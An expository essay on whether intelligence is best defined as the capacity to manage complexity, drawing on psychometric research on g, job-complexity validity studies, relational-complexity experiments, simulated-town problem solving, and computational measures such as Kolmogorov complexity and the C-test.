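# Intelligence as the capacity to manage complexity, and the limits of intelligence enhancement

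## What does it mean to define intelligence as managing complexity?

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but some proposals tie it to complexity. *Why g Matters* (1997), by the intelligence researcher Linda Gottfredson, describes it as "essentially the ability to deal with cognitive complexity". The paper is about g, the general intelligence factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and g is the statistical measure of what those performances share. Gottfredson based her description largely on studies of work, where higher g gives a larger advantage in more complex tasks.

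Whether she is right matters because research, medicine and government all face problems with too many interacting parts for anyone to follow. If intelligence simply is the capacity to manage such problems, then more of it, in people or in machines, should solve them. This inference may be partly correct, but it depends on several separate claims and on a word with at least five everyday meanings.

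Others had linked intelligence to complexity before Gottfredson. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). In a 1952 psychology dictionary, J. Drever made the degree of intelligence proportional to the complexity or abstractness of the relationships a person can grasp. J. Peterson described a biological mechanism that brings together "a complexity of stimuli" and gives them a somewhat unified effect in behaviour. Among the AI researchers, Ben Goertzel wrote of achieving complex goals in complex environments, and H. Nakashima of processing information properly in a complex environment. Marvin Minsky's definition, the ability to solve hard problems, is similar but does not use the word. Only about ten of the definitions mention complexity or complication,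 roughly half as many as mention learning. Two of those ten, a statement with 52 expert signatories and one from the American Psychological Association, list the grasp of complex ideas as one ability among several.

Researchers have long disagreed about how to define intelligence. According to an EBSCO reference article, a journal published the views of fourteen leading investigators in 1921, and two psychologists collected those of twenty-four experts in 1986. Two decades later, Legg and Hutter still found no standard definition.

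More recently, *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* (Schroeder, 2024) treats intelligence as a capacity to eliminate or decrease the complexity of information. This differs slightly from Gottfredson's idea. "Managing" complexity can mean keeping all of a tangle in view or making it disappear, as Alexander does in the story Schroeder uses as an illustration. Schroeder expects the objection that complexity is too poorly understood to be used in a definition, and replies that fields such as computing and the study of dynamical systems have made considerable progress on the concept. This reply is weaker than it might be because each field has developed its own concept of complexity.

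Gottfredson has since argued, in *g Theory*, that "intelligence" is no longer a scientifically useful concept because scholars have applied it to too many things, and that expert consensus cannot create or banish a natural phenomenon. She prefers to study g and describe it with evidence from genes, brains, tests and jobs. Her 1997 sentence is therefore best read as a description of g. Using it to define intelligence in general, for machines as well as people, is a further step.

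### What people call complexity

Cooking four dishes in one oven is complex because many variables interact. Each dish has its own time and temperature, and moving one changes what is possible for the rest. A telephone directory is complex in a different way, because it takes a long description. No rule generates the numbers, so any copy must list them all, but nobody has to think about two entries at once. Finding the shortest delivery route through twenty addresses is easy to describe but takes a lot of computation. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and a driver who tried each in turn would never finish.

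Some systems change while one acts on them, and Gottfredson gives diabetes as an example. Before each meal, many patients must adjust their insulin to the carbohydrate in the meal, their current blood glucose and the exercise they expect to do. A wrong dose can make blood glucose drop sharply, and so can a late meal after the right dose. Patients must manage this all day, every day, with little training or supervision.

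Complexity also arises when many people are involved. If twelve households share a leaking roof, any competent builder could mend it, but it can take a year to get all twelve to agree on a price, pay their shares and trust that their neighbours will pay too.

Skill at one of these doesn't necessarily carry over to another. For example, a person who runs the kitchen well may be hopeless at the residents' meeting. Even specialists use "complexity" to mean different things. Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that computer scientists measure an algorithm's complexity by the time or memory it uses, and a neural network's complexity generally by its number of layers.

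Complexity, in the broad sense, is how many parts of a problem or system someone must consider together and how strongly those parts interact. By that standard, the oven, the insulin and the roof are complex, and the telephone directory barely is. The term also has narrower senses. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and computational complexity is how the time or memory needed to solve a class of problems grows with problem size.

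### Definitions, correlates and performance

Much of the evidence in this area concerns correlates of intelligence, which tend to accompany it, while a definition must state what intelligence is. Chen cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues that pooled experiments in which the same people took an IQ test and a test of complex problem solving. The problem-solving tests often use a microworld, a simulated system with many linked variables that the subject must learn to control, such as a shop that has to reach a certain revenue. The overall correlation was 0.43, so the two sets of scores share about 18 per cent of their variation. If both tests measured the same capacity without error, the correlation would be 1. The shortfall may come from noisy tests or from a real difference between the two abilities, and nobody can tell which from the correlation alone. Even a much higher correlation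 would not establish a definition, because two distinct things can correlate almost perfectly, as the lengths of a person's left and right feet do.

Capacity also differs from performance. Gottfredson calls intelligence a maximal trait, meaning what a person can do when circumstances are favourable. People do worse when they are tired, in pain, drunk or bored, but their maximum stays the same, and she suspects that many people, perhaps most, routinely work below theirs. She relies on the psychologist John Carroll, who defined an ability by the levels of difficulty at which individuals succeed on a defined class of tasks when all conditions appear favourable. On that model, a tester could measure the capacity to manage complexity by adding interacting parts to a task one at a time, keeping everything else comfortable, and noting where the person starts to fail. This assumes that the tester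 can count interacting parts without looking at who fails, and it is not obvious that they can.

A solver's performance can also exceed their own capacity. Chen imagines an ordinary person controlling a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. Together they solve more problems than the person does alone, but Chen holds that the level of intelligence is similar because the same person is in charge. This intuition is strong because the robot adds mostly physical ability. It weakens if the machine does part of the thinking, and anyone measuring intelligence then has to decide whether to measure the person or the pair.

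### Carnap's four tests

In 1950, while working on the concept of probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out how to judge a proposed definition of a vague word. His method, which he called explication, replaces an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one that scientists can use. Because the everyday concept is inexact, no replacement can be the correct one, but some are more satisfactory than others. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, quotes Carnap's four requirements for a replacement in *Working Definition*, a page of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

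Similarity means that the new concept should apply in most cases where people used the old one, though Carnap permitted considerable differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Methodology* recounts his example of the whale, which everyday speech once counted as a fish and which biologists found it useful to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* adds the case of "planet", whose 2006 definition by the International Astronomical Union excluded Pluto and kept the other eight. But Chen remarks that nobody would accept the time someone takes to run 100 metres as a definition of intelligence, however well it met the other requirements. The complexity definition meets the similarity requirement if the people, animals and machines we ordinarily call intelligent are the ones that manage complexity well.

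Exactness requires explicit rules of use. Carnap sympathised with the philosopher Arne Naess's comparative notion, on which one expression is more precise than another, roughly, if it admits only some of the other's interpretations. "Managing complexity" is inexact as it stands. In a 2002 mailing-list message, *intelligence*, Goertzel wrote that his own definition becomes rigorous once someone attaches a suitable mathematical formalisation of complexity, but that such formalisations rest on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines" (idealised computers that can run any program) and do not connect easily with an IQ test.

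A concept is fruitful if it appears in many general laws, as temperature does. An exact definition does not guarantee this. Carnap noted that some psychologists had defined a quantity by describing tests exactly, failed to find laws connecting it with anything else, and finally discarded it. A fruitful measure of complexity would let someone examine an unfamiliar task and predict who will manage it before anyone has tried.

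Carnap ranked simplicity last, using it to choose among concepts that do about equally well on the other three requirements. All four are matters of degree, and doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. For example, the speed at which someone solves 1,000 equations is an exact and simple measure, but it bears little resemblance to what people mean by intelligence.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) applied versions of the four tests to his own field and favoured a rival definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen applied them to "complex problem solving", a definition close to Gottfredson's, and found it perfectly simple, but judged its lack of exactness to be its most significant flaw.

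Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. That answer is probably good enough for work within a science. Strawson's objection has more force where people care about intelligence because of what they hope it will do. If an engineer defined complexity as description length, a machine that was superb at finding short descriptions would be highly intelligent by definition, even if it could not help the twelve households fix their leaking roof.

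### The argument and what would make it false

The hopeful argument about intelligence and progress seldom appears in full. A forum essay, *The harnessing of complexity*, comes near it. Its author expects that people will use self-organising processes to create "targeted complexity" in machines and so solve problems that they had thought unsolvable. (The author does not share Gottfredson's definition, and understands intelligence as a measure of our ignorance of how a decision-making system works.) One commenter suggested doing without the word "complexity" and asked for more specific predictions. The argument is easier to examine as three premises and a conclusion:

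1. Intelligence is the capacity to manage complexity.
2. Complexity beyond present capacity limits progress.
3. People can raise that capacity, in themselves or in machines.
4. Therefore, raising it removes the limits.

The first premise, that intelligence is the capacity to manage complexity, would be false if some people or machines were highly intelligent by every other sign but no better than average at managing complexity, or the reverse. It would also be false if there were no single capacity, only unrelated skills for handling ovens, routes and residents' meetings. If "complex" just means "what less intelligent solvers find hard", the premise is true by definition, so nobody could discover a counterexample and nothing about the world would follow from it.

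The second premise is false if progress is held back mainly by other limits, such as informational limits, organisational limits and bottlenecks, rather than by complexity beyond anyone's grasp. An informational limit is set by what evidence is available, not by how well anyone processes it. If no one has ever compared two drugs, and nothing else in the records bears on the difference between them, a more intelligent reader of those records still cannot tell which works better. An organisational limit comes from the effort and resources needed to coordinate, inform and motivate many agents, as with the roof. A bottleneck is an input that caps the output of a process however plentiful the other inputs are. For example, a laboratory with brilliant staff but only one microscope can examine only as many samples as that microscope can handle. A weaker version of the premise, that complexity is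 one limit among several, is much harder to refute, but it supports only a weaker conclusion.

The third premise concerns intelligence enhancement, which is any lasting increase in the problem-solving capacity of people, machines or the two together. Coffee therefore doesn't count, nor do drugs such as modafinil, which Gottfredson describes as temporarily sustaining effort and attention. She sees no compelling evidence that any educational, brain-training, nutritional or pharmacological intervention has yet raised a person's maximum problem-solving capacity; nutrition helps only people with a deficiency, and the apparent gains from education and training programmes either fade or do not generalise. If she is right, that counts against enhancing people without machines. The premise is false only if machines, and people working with machines, cannot be enhanced either, or if no form of enhancement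 would be enough to manage the complexity that matters.

The conclusion could fail even if all three premises are true. First, "complexity" may change meaning between premises. Premise 1 reads most naturally as being about the variables one mind can hold together, and premise 2 as being about how the parts of a whole society are entangled. If the meaning does change, the conclusion doesn't follow. Second, the increase in capacity may be too small, since a modest increase removes only the limits just above the old level.

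Gottfredson observes that modernity and technology have made life both better and more complex, and that treatment regimens for diabetes and other chronic diseases are becoming steadily harder for patients of every ability level to carry out. In these cases, improving the treatment also makes the patient's job harder.

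## Does human intelligence behave like a capacity for complexity?

The idea that intelligence is a capacity for complexity came from research on people, and psychologists have more than a century of test results to check it against. If the idea is right, general ability should matter more when a task requires people to consider more interacting parts at once, and it should matter a great deal when they try to control a complicated system. There is fairly good evidence that harder mental work draws more on general ability, but people with high test scores are only moderately better at controlling complicated systems.

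### How psychologists calculate g loadings

To measure g, psychologists give many people a varied set of mental tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles and memory for digits, and correlate every test with every other. They then use factor analysis to look for hidden variables that could produce these correlations. Gottfredson identifies g with the first principal factor, roughly the variable that accounts for the largest share of what the tests have in common. A test's g loading is its correlation with this factor.

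Suppose that scores on pattern puzzles correlate 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with vocabulary, and that arithmetic correlates 0.56 with vocabulary. If the tests correlate only because they share one factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 cancels the loadings of arithmetic and vocabulary and leaves the square of the puzzles' loading, 0.81. The puzzles therefore have a loading of 0.9, arithmetic 0.8 and vocabulary 0.7. Real batteries contain more tests and never fit exactly, so a computer finds the loadings that fit best.

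The calculation uses only people's scores and ignores what the tests ask them to do, so any feature that the tests with high loadings share is a discovery about the tests. The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that loadings tend to rise with the amount of mental manipulation a task demands. Raven's Matrices, in which people infer the rules behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece, usually has a high loading, while tests of rote repetition usually have lower ones.

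Digit span is the standard example. A tester reads out a list of digits at about one per second, and the person repeats it either in the same order (forward span) or in reverse (backward span). To reverse the list, they must keep all of it in mind while reordering it. Jensen and Richard Figueroa reported in 1975 that backward span correlated more strongly with IQ than forward span did. Differences in vocabulary or general knowledge are unlikely to explain this, because both versions use the same digits.

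Later work complicates this example. *Working memory, intelligence, and life success* (Mashburn, Burgoyne and Engle, 2023) describes a 1999 study in which Engle and colleagues used backward span and two forward versions to measure short-term memory. They used more demanding tasks to measure working memory, the ability to maintain and manipulate information. In their statistical model, working memory predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, with a coefficient of 0.59. Once they accounted for working memory, short-term memory did not significantly improve the prediction. For adults, reversing a few digits may be too easy to show what makes complex tasks different.

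Even if loadings do rise with manipulation, g need not be a single capacity. Early in the twentieth century, Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate positively without any general ability. If the mind has many independent processes and each test uses a random selection of them, any two tests will correlate because their selections overlap. The loading of each test will be about the square root of the share of processes it uses, so a test that uses 16 per cent of them has a loading of 0.4, and one that uses 64 per cent has a loading of 0.8. If complex tasks use more processes, they will have higher loadings, as Jensen observed. Mashburn and colleagues allow that g may either explain the correlations or emerge from them. If Thomson's account is closer to the truth, intelligence is a collection of capacities that complex tasks happen to use together, and improving one of them might help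 with little else.

### Complex jobs and the people who do them

The idea can also be tested by looking at work. Higher-status occupations recruit from higher in the IQ range. In *g, Jobs, and Life*, Gottfredson (2001) reports that the median applicant's IQ rises from about 87 for factory packers to 120 for attorneys. But employers may simply prefer clever staff, so she looked at what the jobs require.

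Her data covered most occupational titles in the United States around 1970. Each occupation had scores on 32 broad dimensions from the Position Analysis Questionnaire, which job analysts use to describe work, and ratings of how much it required each aptitude measured by a government test battery. She ran a principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to find which of these scores and ratings rise and fall together from job to job. The jobs take the place of the people, and the jobs' attributes take the place of the tests.

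The analysis produced ten uncorrelated factors. Gottfredson named the dominant one "overall complexity". Jobs high on it involve using many sources of information, processing that information, making decisions and communicating the resulting judgements. They also need verbal, numerical and clerical aptitude, but not physical strength. The other nine factors included working with complex things, vigilance with machines and catering to people.

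Gottfredson also checked the factors against job attributes she had left out of the analysis. Compiling, combining and analysing information correlated more strongly with overall complexity than transcribing information or holding it in short-term memory. This resembles the difference between reversing a list of digits and repeating it. Complex jobs also had more prestige, less supervision, more psychological stress and a greater need for continuous training.

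One weakness of Gottfredson's analysis is that it included ratings of cognitive aptitudes, which made a factor related to mental work more likely to emerge. But the result does not depend entirely on that choice. R. D. Arvey analysed 140 petrochemical industry jobs using different attributes and found that a "judgment and reasoning" factor distinguished them best. Sociologists had also already found a complexity dimension among occupations. The name of Gottfredson's factor is more open to question. Using many sources of information is close to considering many parts together, but a job can require constant learning or careful communication without having many interacting parts.

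To find out whether able people do complex work better, researchers correlate test scores with later job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating. This correlation is the test's validity. In 1984 John and Ronda Hunter published figures from 515 validity studies by the US Employment Service. They sorted the jobs by complexity using the government's occupational dictionary, in which analysts had rated what workers do with data and things. Psychomotor ability, in the last column, is mostly coordination and dexterity.

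| Kind of work | Validity of general mental ability | Validity of psychomotor ability |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up complex machinery | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Synthesising or coordinating information | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Analysing, compiling or computing | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Copying or comparing | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Feeding or unloading machines | 0.23 | 0.48 |

General mental ability predicts performance more than twice as well in the most complex jobs as in the simplest, while dexterity shows roughly the opposite pattern. This is some of the best evidence for Gottfredson's description of g, because if the tests measured only good education or willingness to please, there would be no obvious reason for them to predict performance better in more complex work. She adds that experience, like dexterity, predicts performance less well as jobs become more complex.

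The Hunters' figures depend heavily on statistical corrections. Raw correlations are lower, partly because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and partly because of range restriction. If a company hires only its best-scoring applicants, its employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, and the correlation among employees understates how well the test would predict performance across all applicants. Researchers correct for this using U, the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. A correlation r then becomes Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)). With r = 0.32 and U = 1.5, the corrected value is 0.45. If employees' scores are as widely spread as applicants' scores, U is 1 and the correlation stays at 0.32.

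Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much. Many validity studies are concurrent, meaning they test people who already have the job. If the employer did not use the test to hire them, their scores may be spread almost as widely as those of applicants. After removing the corrections they considered unjustified, they lowered the estimated average validity of cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. They concluded that these tests remain useful but predict performance much less well than psychologists had thought. Structured interviews now had a higher average validity, at 0.42, a change that the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology highlights in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*.

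Not everyone accepts the lower figures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, disputed the argument for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. An employer that has never used an ability test may still have hired on school results, which would narrow the range of ability among its staff. Other critics objected that the re-analysis did not control for job complexity. This objection matters more here, because a lower average does not show whether validity still rises with complexity. If the Hunters' figures all contained the same correction, with U at 1.5, removing it would reduce 0.58 to 0.43 for complex jobs and 0.23 to 0.16 for simple ones, so the difference would shrink but not disappear.

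Differences in g also predict performance less well when the complexity is social. Gottfredson distinguishes instrumental tasks, such as repairing an engine or reading a map, from socioemotional ones, such as showing leadership or being a helpful teammate. General ability predicts performance in the technical core of a job better than in these interpersonal parts. She expects that a test built from tasks such as getting along with neighbours or influencing others would measure personality more and g less. But the residents with the leaking roof face a problem with many interacting parts, since what each household will pay depends on what it expects the others to do. If intelligence were the capacity to manage every kind of complexity, it should help with the roof problem as much as with repairing an engine.

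### How many variables people can relate at once

Job ratings are too coarse to count interacting parts. Psychologists had long measured mental capacity by counting items, such as the number of digits a person can remember. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring it by how many things a person can relate at once. "Ana is taller than Ben" relates two people. To work out who is tallest from "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cai", a person has to relate all three people. A proportion, such as 2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9, relates four numbers.

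People can lower this load by chunking several variables into one, as a driver does when thinking about speed instead of distance and time separately, or by taking a problem in steps. Relational complexity is therefore the number of variables that someone still has to relate at once, however many the whole problem contains. To measure the limit, experimenters need problems that people can't chunk or split into steps.

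Graeme Halford and his colleagues used statistical interactions for this purpose in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Suppose a fertiliser helps tomatoes more than it helps beans. That is a two-way interaction, because the fertiliser's effect depends on the crop. If the difference in its effect on the two crops is larger in wet soil than in dry soil, the interaction is three-way, and if that in turn depends on the amount of sun, it is four-way. A person cannot find a four-way interaction by studying the variables in separate pairs and adding up the results. If each variable has two values, each added variable also doubles the number of conditions to compare, from 4 with two variables to 32 with five.

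About thirty academics and others who were used to reading such data looked at bar charts of invented results and completed written descriptions of the interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems, and on five-way problems the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell as the interactions became more complex, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The university also warns that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision.

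A limit of about four variables is consistent with Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four*, which puts the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items. But the limit is also a problem for defining intelligence as the capacity to manage complexity. The academics in Halford's experiment were presumably well above average in intelligence, yet they couldn't handle five variables. If adults differ by only one or two in the number of variables they can handle, the size of this store can hardly account directly for the large differences in what they achieve. Researchers who study systems with hundreds of variables manage by chunking, drawing diagrams, and working on one part at a time. Much of their skill lies in arranging a problem so that they never need to think about five interacting variables at once.

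Working memory may connect these small limits with general ability. Mashburn and colleagues give the example of calculating (3 × 17) + 2 in one's head, which requires remembering 51 while adding 2. In the operation span test, people check sums while trying to remember letters that appear between them. In 1990, Kyllonen and Christal studied more than 2,000 people and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory and fluid intelligence after removing measurement error. Psychologists might have been able to explain g as working memory if the correlation had been 1, but later meta-analyses put it nearer 0.70, so working memory and fluid intelligence share about half of their reliable variation.

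Mashburn and colleagues attribute most of that overlap to attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and resist distraction. On their account, someone solving a problem has to keep in mind the facts and hypotheses that are still useful and let go of the ones that have failed. In one of their analyses, attention control had a loading of 0.98 on g. They still consider attention control only part of the explanation, and a correlation this high does not show that training attention would raise intelligence. But it does suggest that people fail at complex tasks partly because they keep thinking about things that don't help, as well as because they can't hold enough useful information in mind.

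### Running a simulated town

If intelligence is the capacity to manage complexity, it should be most useful to someone who has to manage a complex system over time. Around 1980 the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues built such a system, a computer simulation of a small town called Lohhausen, with about 2,000 linked variables. Forty-eight people each served as mayor for ten simulated years over eight sessions. They told the experimenter what they wanted to do about taxes, housing or the town's watch factory, and the computer calculated the consequences, including unintended ones.

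Dörner's team judged the mayors on a combination of outcomes, such as the town's finances, employment and residents' satisfaction. Intelligence test scores barely correlated with success. Taken at face value, this result refutes the definition in the setting where it should hold best.

The result is difficult to take entirely at face value, though, because Lohhausen is hard to score. One mayor may leave a full treasury and another contented residents, and nobody knows the best outcome a mayor could have achieved. An early mistake also changes every later problem, so two mayors soon face different towns. In addition, each mayor governed only one town, so Lohhausen was in effect a test with one very long item. Gottfredson explains that IQ tests measure g well because they contain many items. Chance and specific knowledge affect each answer, but these influences cancel out over the whole test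 while the small effect of g accumulates.

Later researchers used smaller microworlds. In the Tailorshop, the participant runs a clothing business with 24 variables and is usually scored on the company's final value. Early studies by Wiebke Putz-Osterloh again found little correlation between performance and intelligence, but a correlation appeared when participants could see a diagram of how the variables were connected. Intelligence test scores may therefore better predict how well people reason with known connections than how well they discover hidden ones.

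The newest approach replaces one large system with a series of small ones, each taking a few minutes. A participant might adjust three medicines and watch three symptoms, draw a diagram of which medicine affects which symptom, then try to bring the symptoms to target levels. The designers wrote the equations, so they know the correct diagram and the best moves. The computer also logs every action, and Weise (2024) used such logs in a doctoral dissertation. These logs let researchers score a participant's method as well as the result. A good method is to change only one medicine at a time.

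The correlation of 0.43 that Chen cites comes from *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015), which combined 47 studies containing 60 independent samples and 13,740 participants. Some theorists had expected intelligence and complex problem solving to be completely separate and others had expected them to be identical, and individual studies had supported both views. The correlation varied significantly with the choice of problem-solving test but not with the choice of intelligence test. The newest approach to testing problem solving gave the strongest correlations.

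People who regard complex problem solving as a distinct skill can cite Sascha Wüstenberg and colleagues, who found in 2012 that scores on the newer tests predicted students' grades beyond what a matrices test could. But a matrices test covers only part of intelligence, and much of this advantage disappeared when André Kretzschmar and colleagues used a broader set of intelligence tests in 2016.

If the microworlds are instead noisy measures of the same capacity, a rough calculation shows how noisy they would have to be. Random error multiplies the true correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A test's reliability is the correlation it would have with an equivalent version of itself. If 0.43 is an uncorrected figure and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 1 would mean that the microworld's reliability is only about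 0.21. This is very low, but perhaps not absurd for a single simulated town. Ten such systems together would have a reliability of about 0.73, and their combined score should correlate about 0.8 with the intelligence test. The newer tests typically reach only about 0.6, so random error probably explains only part of the shortfall.

Prior knowledge may explain some of the rest. Detlev Leutner reported in 2002 that the correlation between intelligence and performance in computer simulations first rises and then falls as people learn more about the system. This is because someone who knows nothing about a simulated town's economy has little to reason with, while someone who knows it thoroughly can rely on memory.

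The newer tests may also correlate more strongly with intelligence because they have become more like intelligence tests. Their systems have perhaps six variables instead of 2,000, and a participant can analyse them by changing one variable at a time. If this explanation is right, intelligence is most useful in systems that are small and clear enough to analyse, and less useful in a tangled one like Lohhausen. The available studies cannot settle this, because the newer tests are both simpler and more reliable.

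### Is a task complex only because it loads on g?

The argument from g loadings would be circular if psychologists called a task complex only because it has a high loading. To avoid this, researchers must determine a task's complexity from its structure before they see anyone's scores.

The Hunters' job figures partly meet this requirement, since job analysts rated the work without using the workers' test results. But the analysts may have pictured a typical worker in each job and rated the work as more complex if that worker seemed clever. Halford's experiment avoids this problem because the number of interacting variables determines the complexity. However, it measured how the whole group's performance declined as complexity rose, not how strongly performance at each level correlated with g.

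The National Adult Literacy Survey, which Gottfredson also discusses, falls somewhere in between. American adults carried out everyday tasks with written material, and the researchers analysed which features made some tasks harder. The same features, which they named "processing complexity", accounted for difficulty on all three of the survey's scales, and scores on the scales correlated above 0.9. Gottfredson considers the survey a reasonably good test of g, although she knew of no study that had compared it with IQ. The researchers identified these features from difficulties they had already measured, so they did not specify complexity in advance.

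Other studies did find that performance correlates more strongly with intelligence as a task becomes more complex. In 2001 Ian Deary and colleagues reported the reaction times of 900 people in Scotland, most of them about 56 years old. When participants only had to press a button when a signal appeared, their reaction times correlated −0.31 with an intelligence test, so quicker people tended to have higher scores. When they had to choose the correct button out of four, the correlation strengthened to −0.49. Almost anyone can do both tasks, so the result does not depend on people failing. In 1993 Lazar Stankov and John Crawford had people look at three letters and mentally swap their positions between one and four times. Performance correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence as the number of swaps increased.

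These results support the claim that loadings rise with complexity, but the experimenters did not always increase the number of interacting parts. Each exchange of letters involves the same three letters, so further exchanges mainly make the person remember the latest order for longer, through more steps. In 2009, Damian Birney and David Bowman examined this using two tasks that varied in relational complexity and two that varied in other ways. The changes made the problems harder, as expected, but did not consistently strengthen their correlation with fluid intelligence. Birney and Bowman pointed to the need to maintain information over several steps, which a count of the variables in one step leaves out. Researchers can also set complexity beforehand with knapsack problems, in which people choose the most valuable items they can pack within a weight limit.

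Some tests also correlate well with g without being obviously complex. Vocabulary has one of the highest g loadings in the Wechsler intelligence scales, although a person asked what a word means either knows it or doesn't. The usual explanation is that people learn most words by working out their meaning from context, so a vocabulary test measures the results of years of complex reasoning. This is plausible, but it makes the definition harder to test, since almost any piece of knowledge could partly result from past complex reasoning.

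Attention control is harder to explain this way. Mashburn and colleagues measured it with tasks such as the antisaccade test, in which people must look away from a flash. They found moderate to strong correlations among fluid intelligence, working memory, attention control and the ability to distinguish tones by pitch, loudness or duration. Neither looking away from a flash nor comparing two tones involves many interacting parts. Supporters of the definition could reply that real problems are full of irrelevant details, and that ignoring them is part of managing complexity. But they would then need a measure of complexity that counts distractions as well as interacting variables, and that they could apply before seeing who fails a task.

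## Can complexity be measured apart from the solver?

Measuring a task's complexity before seeing who fails it avoids a contradiction. If a task's complexity for a person were just how often that person fails at it, then someone who manages a lot of complexity would be someone who often succeeds at tasks they often fail.

Defining a task's complexity as the share of people who fail it helps a little, because testers could then discover that someone fails easy tasks and passes hard ones. But almost everyone would fail to name a stranger's dog or predict twenty coin tosses, and neither task requires intelligence. To avoid circularity, testers need a measure they can calculate from the task alone, and mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several.

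### Three strings of digits

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, involves no test-takers. It is defined as K(y) = min { L(p) : U(p) = y }, where U is a fixed computer, p is any program that makes U print y, and L(p) is the length of p in bits. The table shows the first twenty digits of three strings, each a million digits long, and the kind of program that prints each string in the fewest bits.

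| First twenty digits | Short program | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| 37373737373737373737 | Print "37" 500,000 times | A few hundred bits |
| 14159265358979323846 | Calculate the decimals of π | A few thousand bits |
| 60283917745029163508 | Print the whole string as it stands | 3.3 million bits |

Suppose the last string came from rolling a ten-sided die. Each roll carries about 3.3 bits of information, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the total number of bits can produce the string, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand bit strings can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

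The die rolls have by far the highest Kolmogorov complexity, but intelligence doesn't help with them. A mathematician and a child would each guess the next digit correctly one time in ten, and either could copy the string out. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2013) points out in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that a truly random string has no "solution", easy or difficult. The decimals of π look just as disorderly, and recognising them takes some insight, yet their complexity is close to that of the repeated 37. According to Perevalov and Grace (2013), in *Information-related complexity*, researchers soon noticed that Kolmogorov complexity measures randomness rather than the internal structure they wanted to measure.

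Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) measures time instead of length. An object's depth is roughly how long a computer takes to produce it from its shortest program, or from one nearly as short. The repeated 37 and the die rolls are both shallow, since the computer only has to print them. The decimals of π are deeper because the computer has to calculate them. This order makes more sense, but depth measures how long a program takes to run, and a person trying to continue a series has to find the program first. The full output of a long, tedious calculation can be very deep even though anyone who has the program could produce it given enough time.

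Leonid Levin's time-penalised measure, Kt, is the smallest value of L(p) + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that print the object, where L(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore raises the total by as much as adding one bit to the program. Length and time are weighted this way because of how long a blind search takes. There are about 2ᴸ programs of length L, so trying them all for t steps each takes about 2ᴸ × t steps, and the logarithm of that number is L + log₂ t. If the program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, Kt is 30 and the search takes about a billion steps. Kt also has the practical advantage that a computer can calculate it for any string, given enough time, which is impossible for K.

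Kt still gives the die rolls the highest value of the three, because no short program prints them. It sensibly measures how hard a pattern is to discover only if one exists, so a tester who uses it has to leave out random strings.

### A test made from short programs

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built an intelligence test on this principle. In their C-test, people see a series of letters and supply the next one. The designers used short programs to generate the series and measured the difficulty of each with a variant of Kt, roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that produces it. They excluded ambiguous series, in which another rule, almost as simple, gives a different next letter. They kept difficulties from 7 to 14 because easier series looked trivial and harder ones challenged even the designers (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012, *IQ tests are not for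 machines, yet*).

*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives some of the items. At difficulty 9, the series is a, d, g, j. Each letter is three places after the last, so the answer is m. At difficulty 12, the series is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every second letter (a, c, e), so the answer is g. At difficulty 14, the series is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, and the answer is d.

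Each level of difficulty has the same number of series, drawn at random. To score a person, the tester multiplies the share of correct answers at each difficulty h by hᵉ and adds up the results. If e is 0, every level counts equally. If e is 1, someone who gets every series right at difficulty 7, half of them at difficulty 8 and none above that scores 7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 11.

When people took the test, their success rates fell as the calculated difficulty rose, and their scores correlated strongly with their IQ test results. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the experimental procedure as amateur and add that many other difficult tasks would also correlate with IQ. Still, the designers had calculated each item's difficulty from the item alone, without circularly defining it by people's success rates, and the result at least roughly predicted how people would do on letter series.

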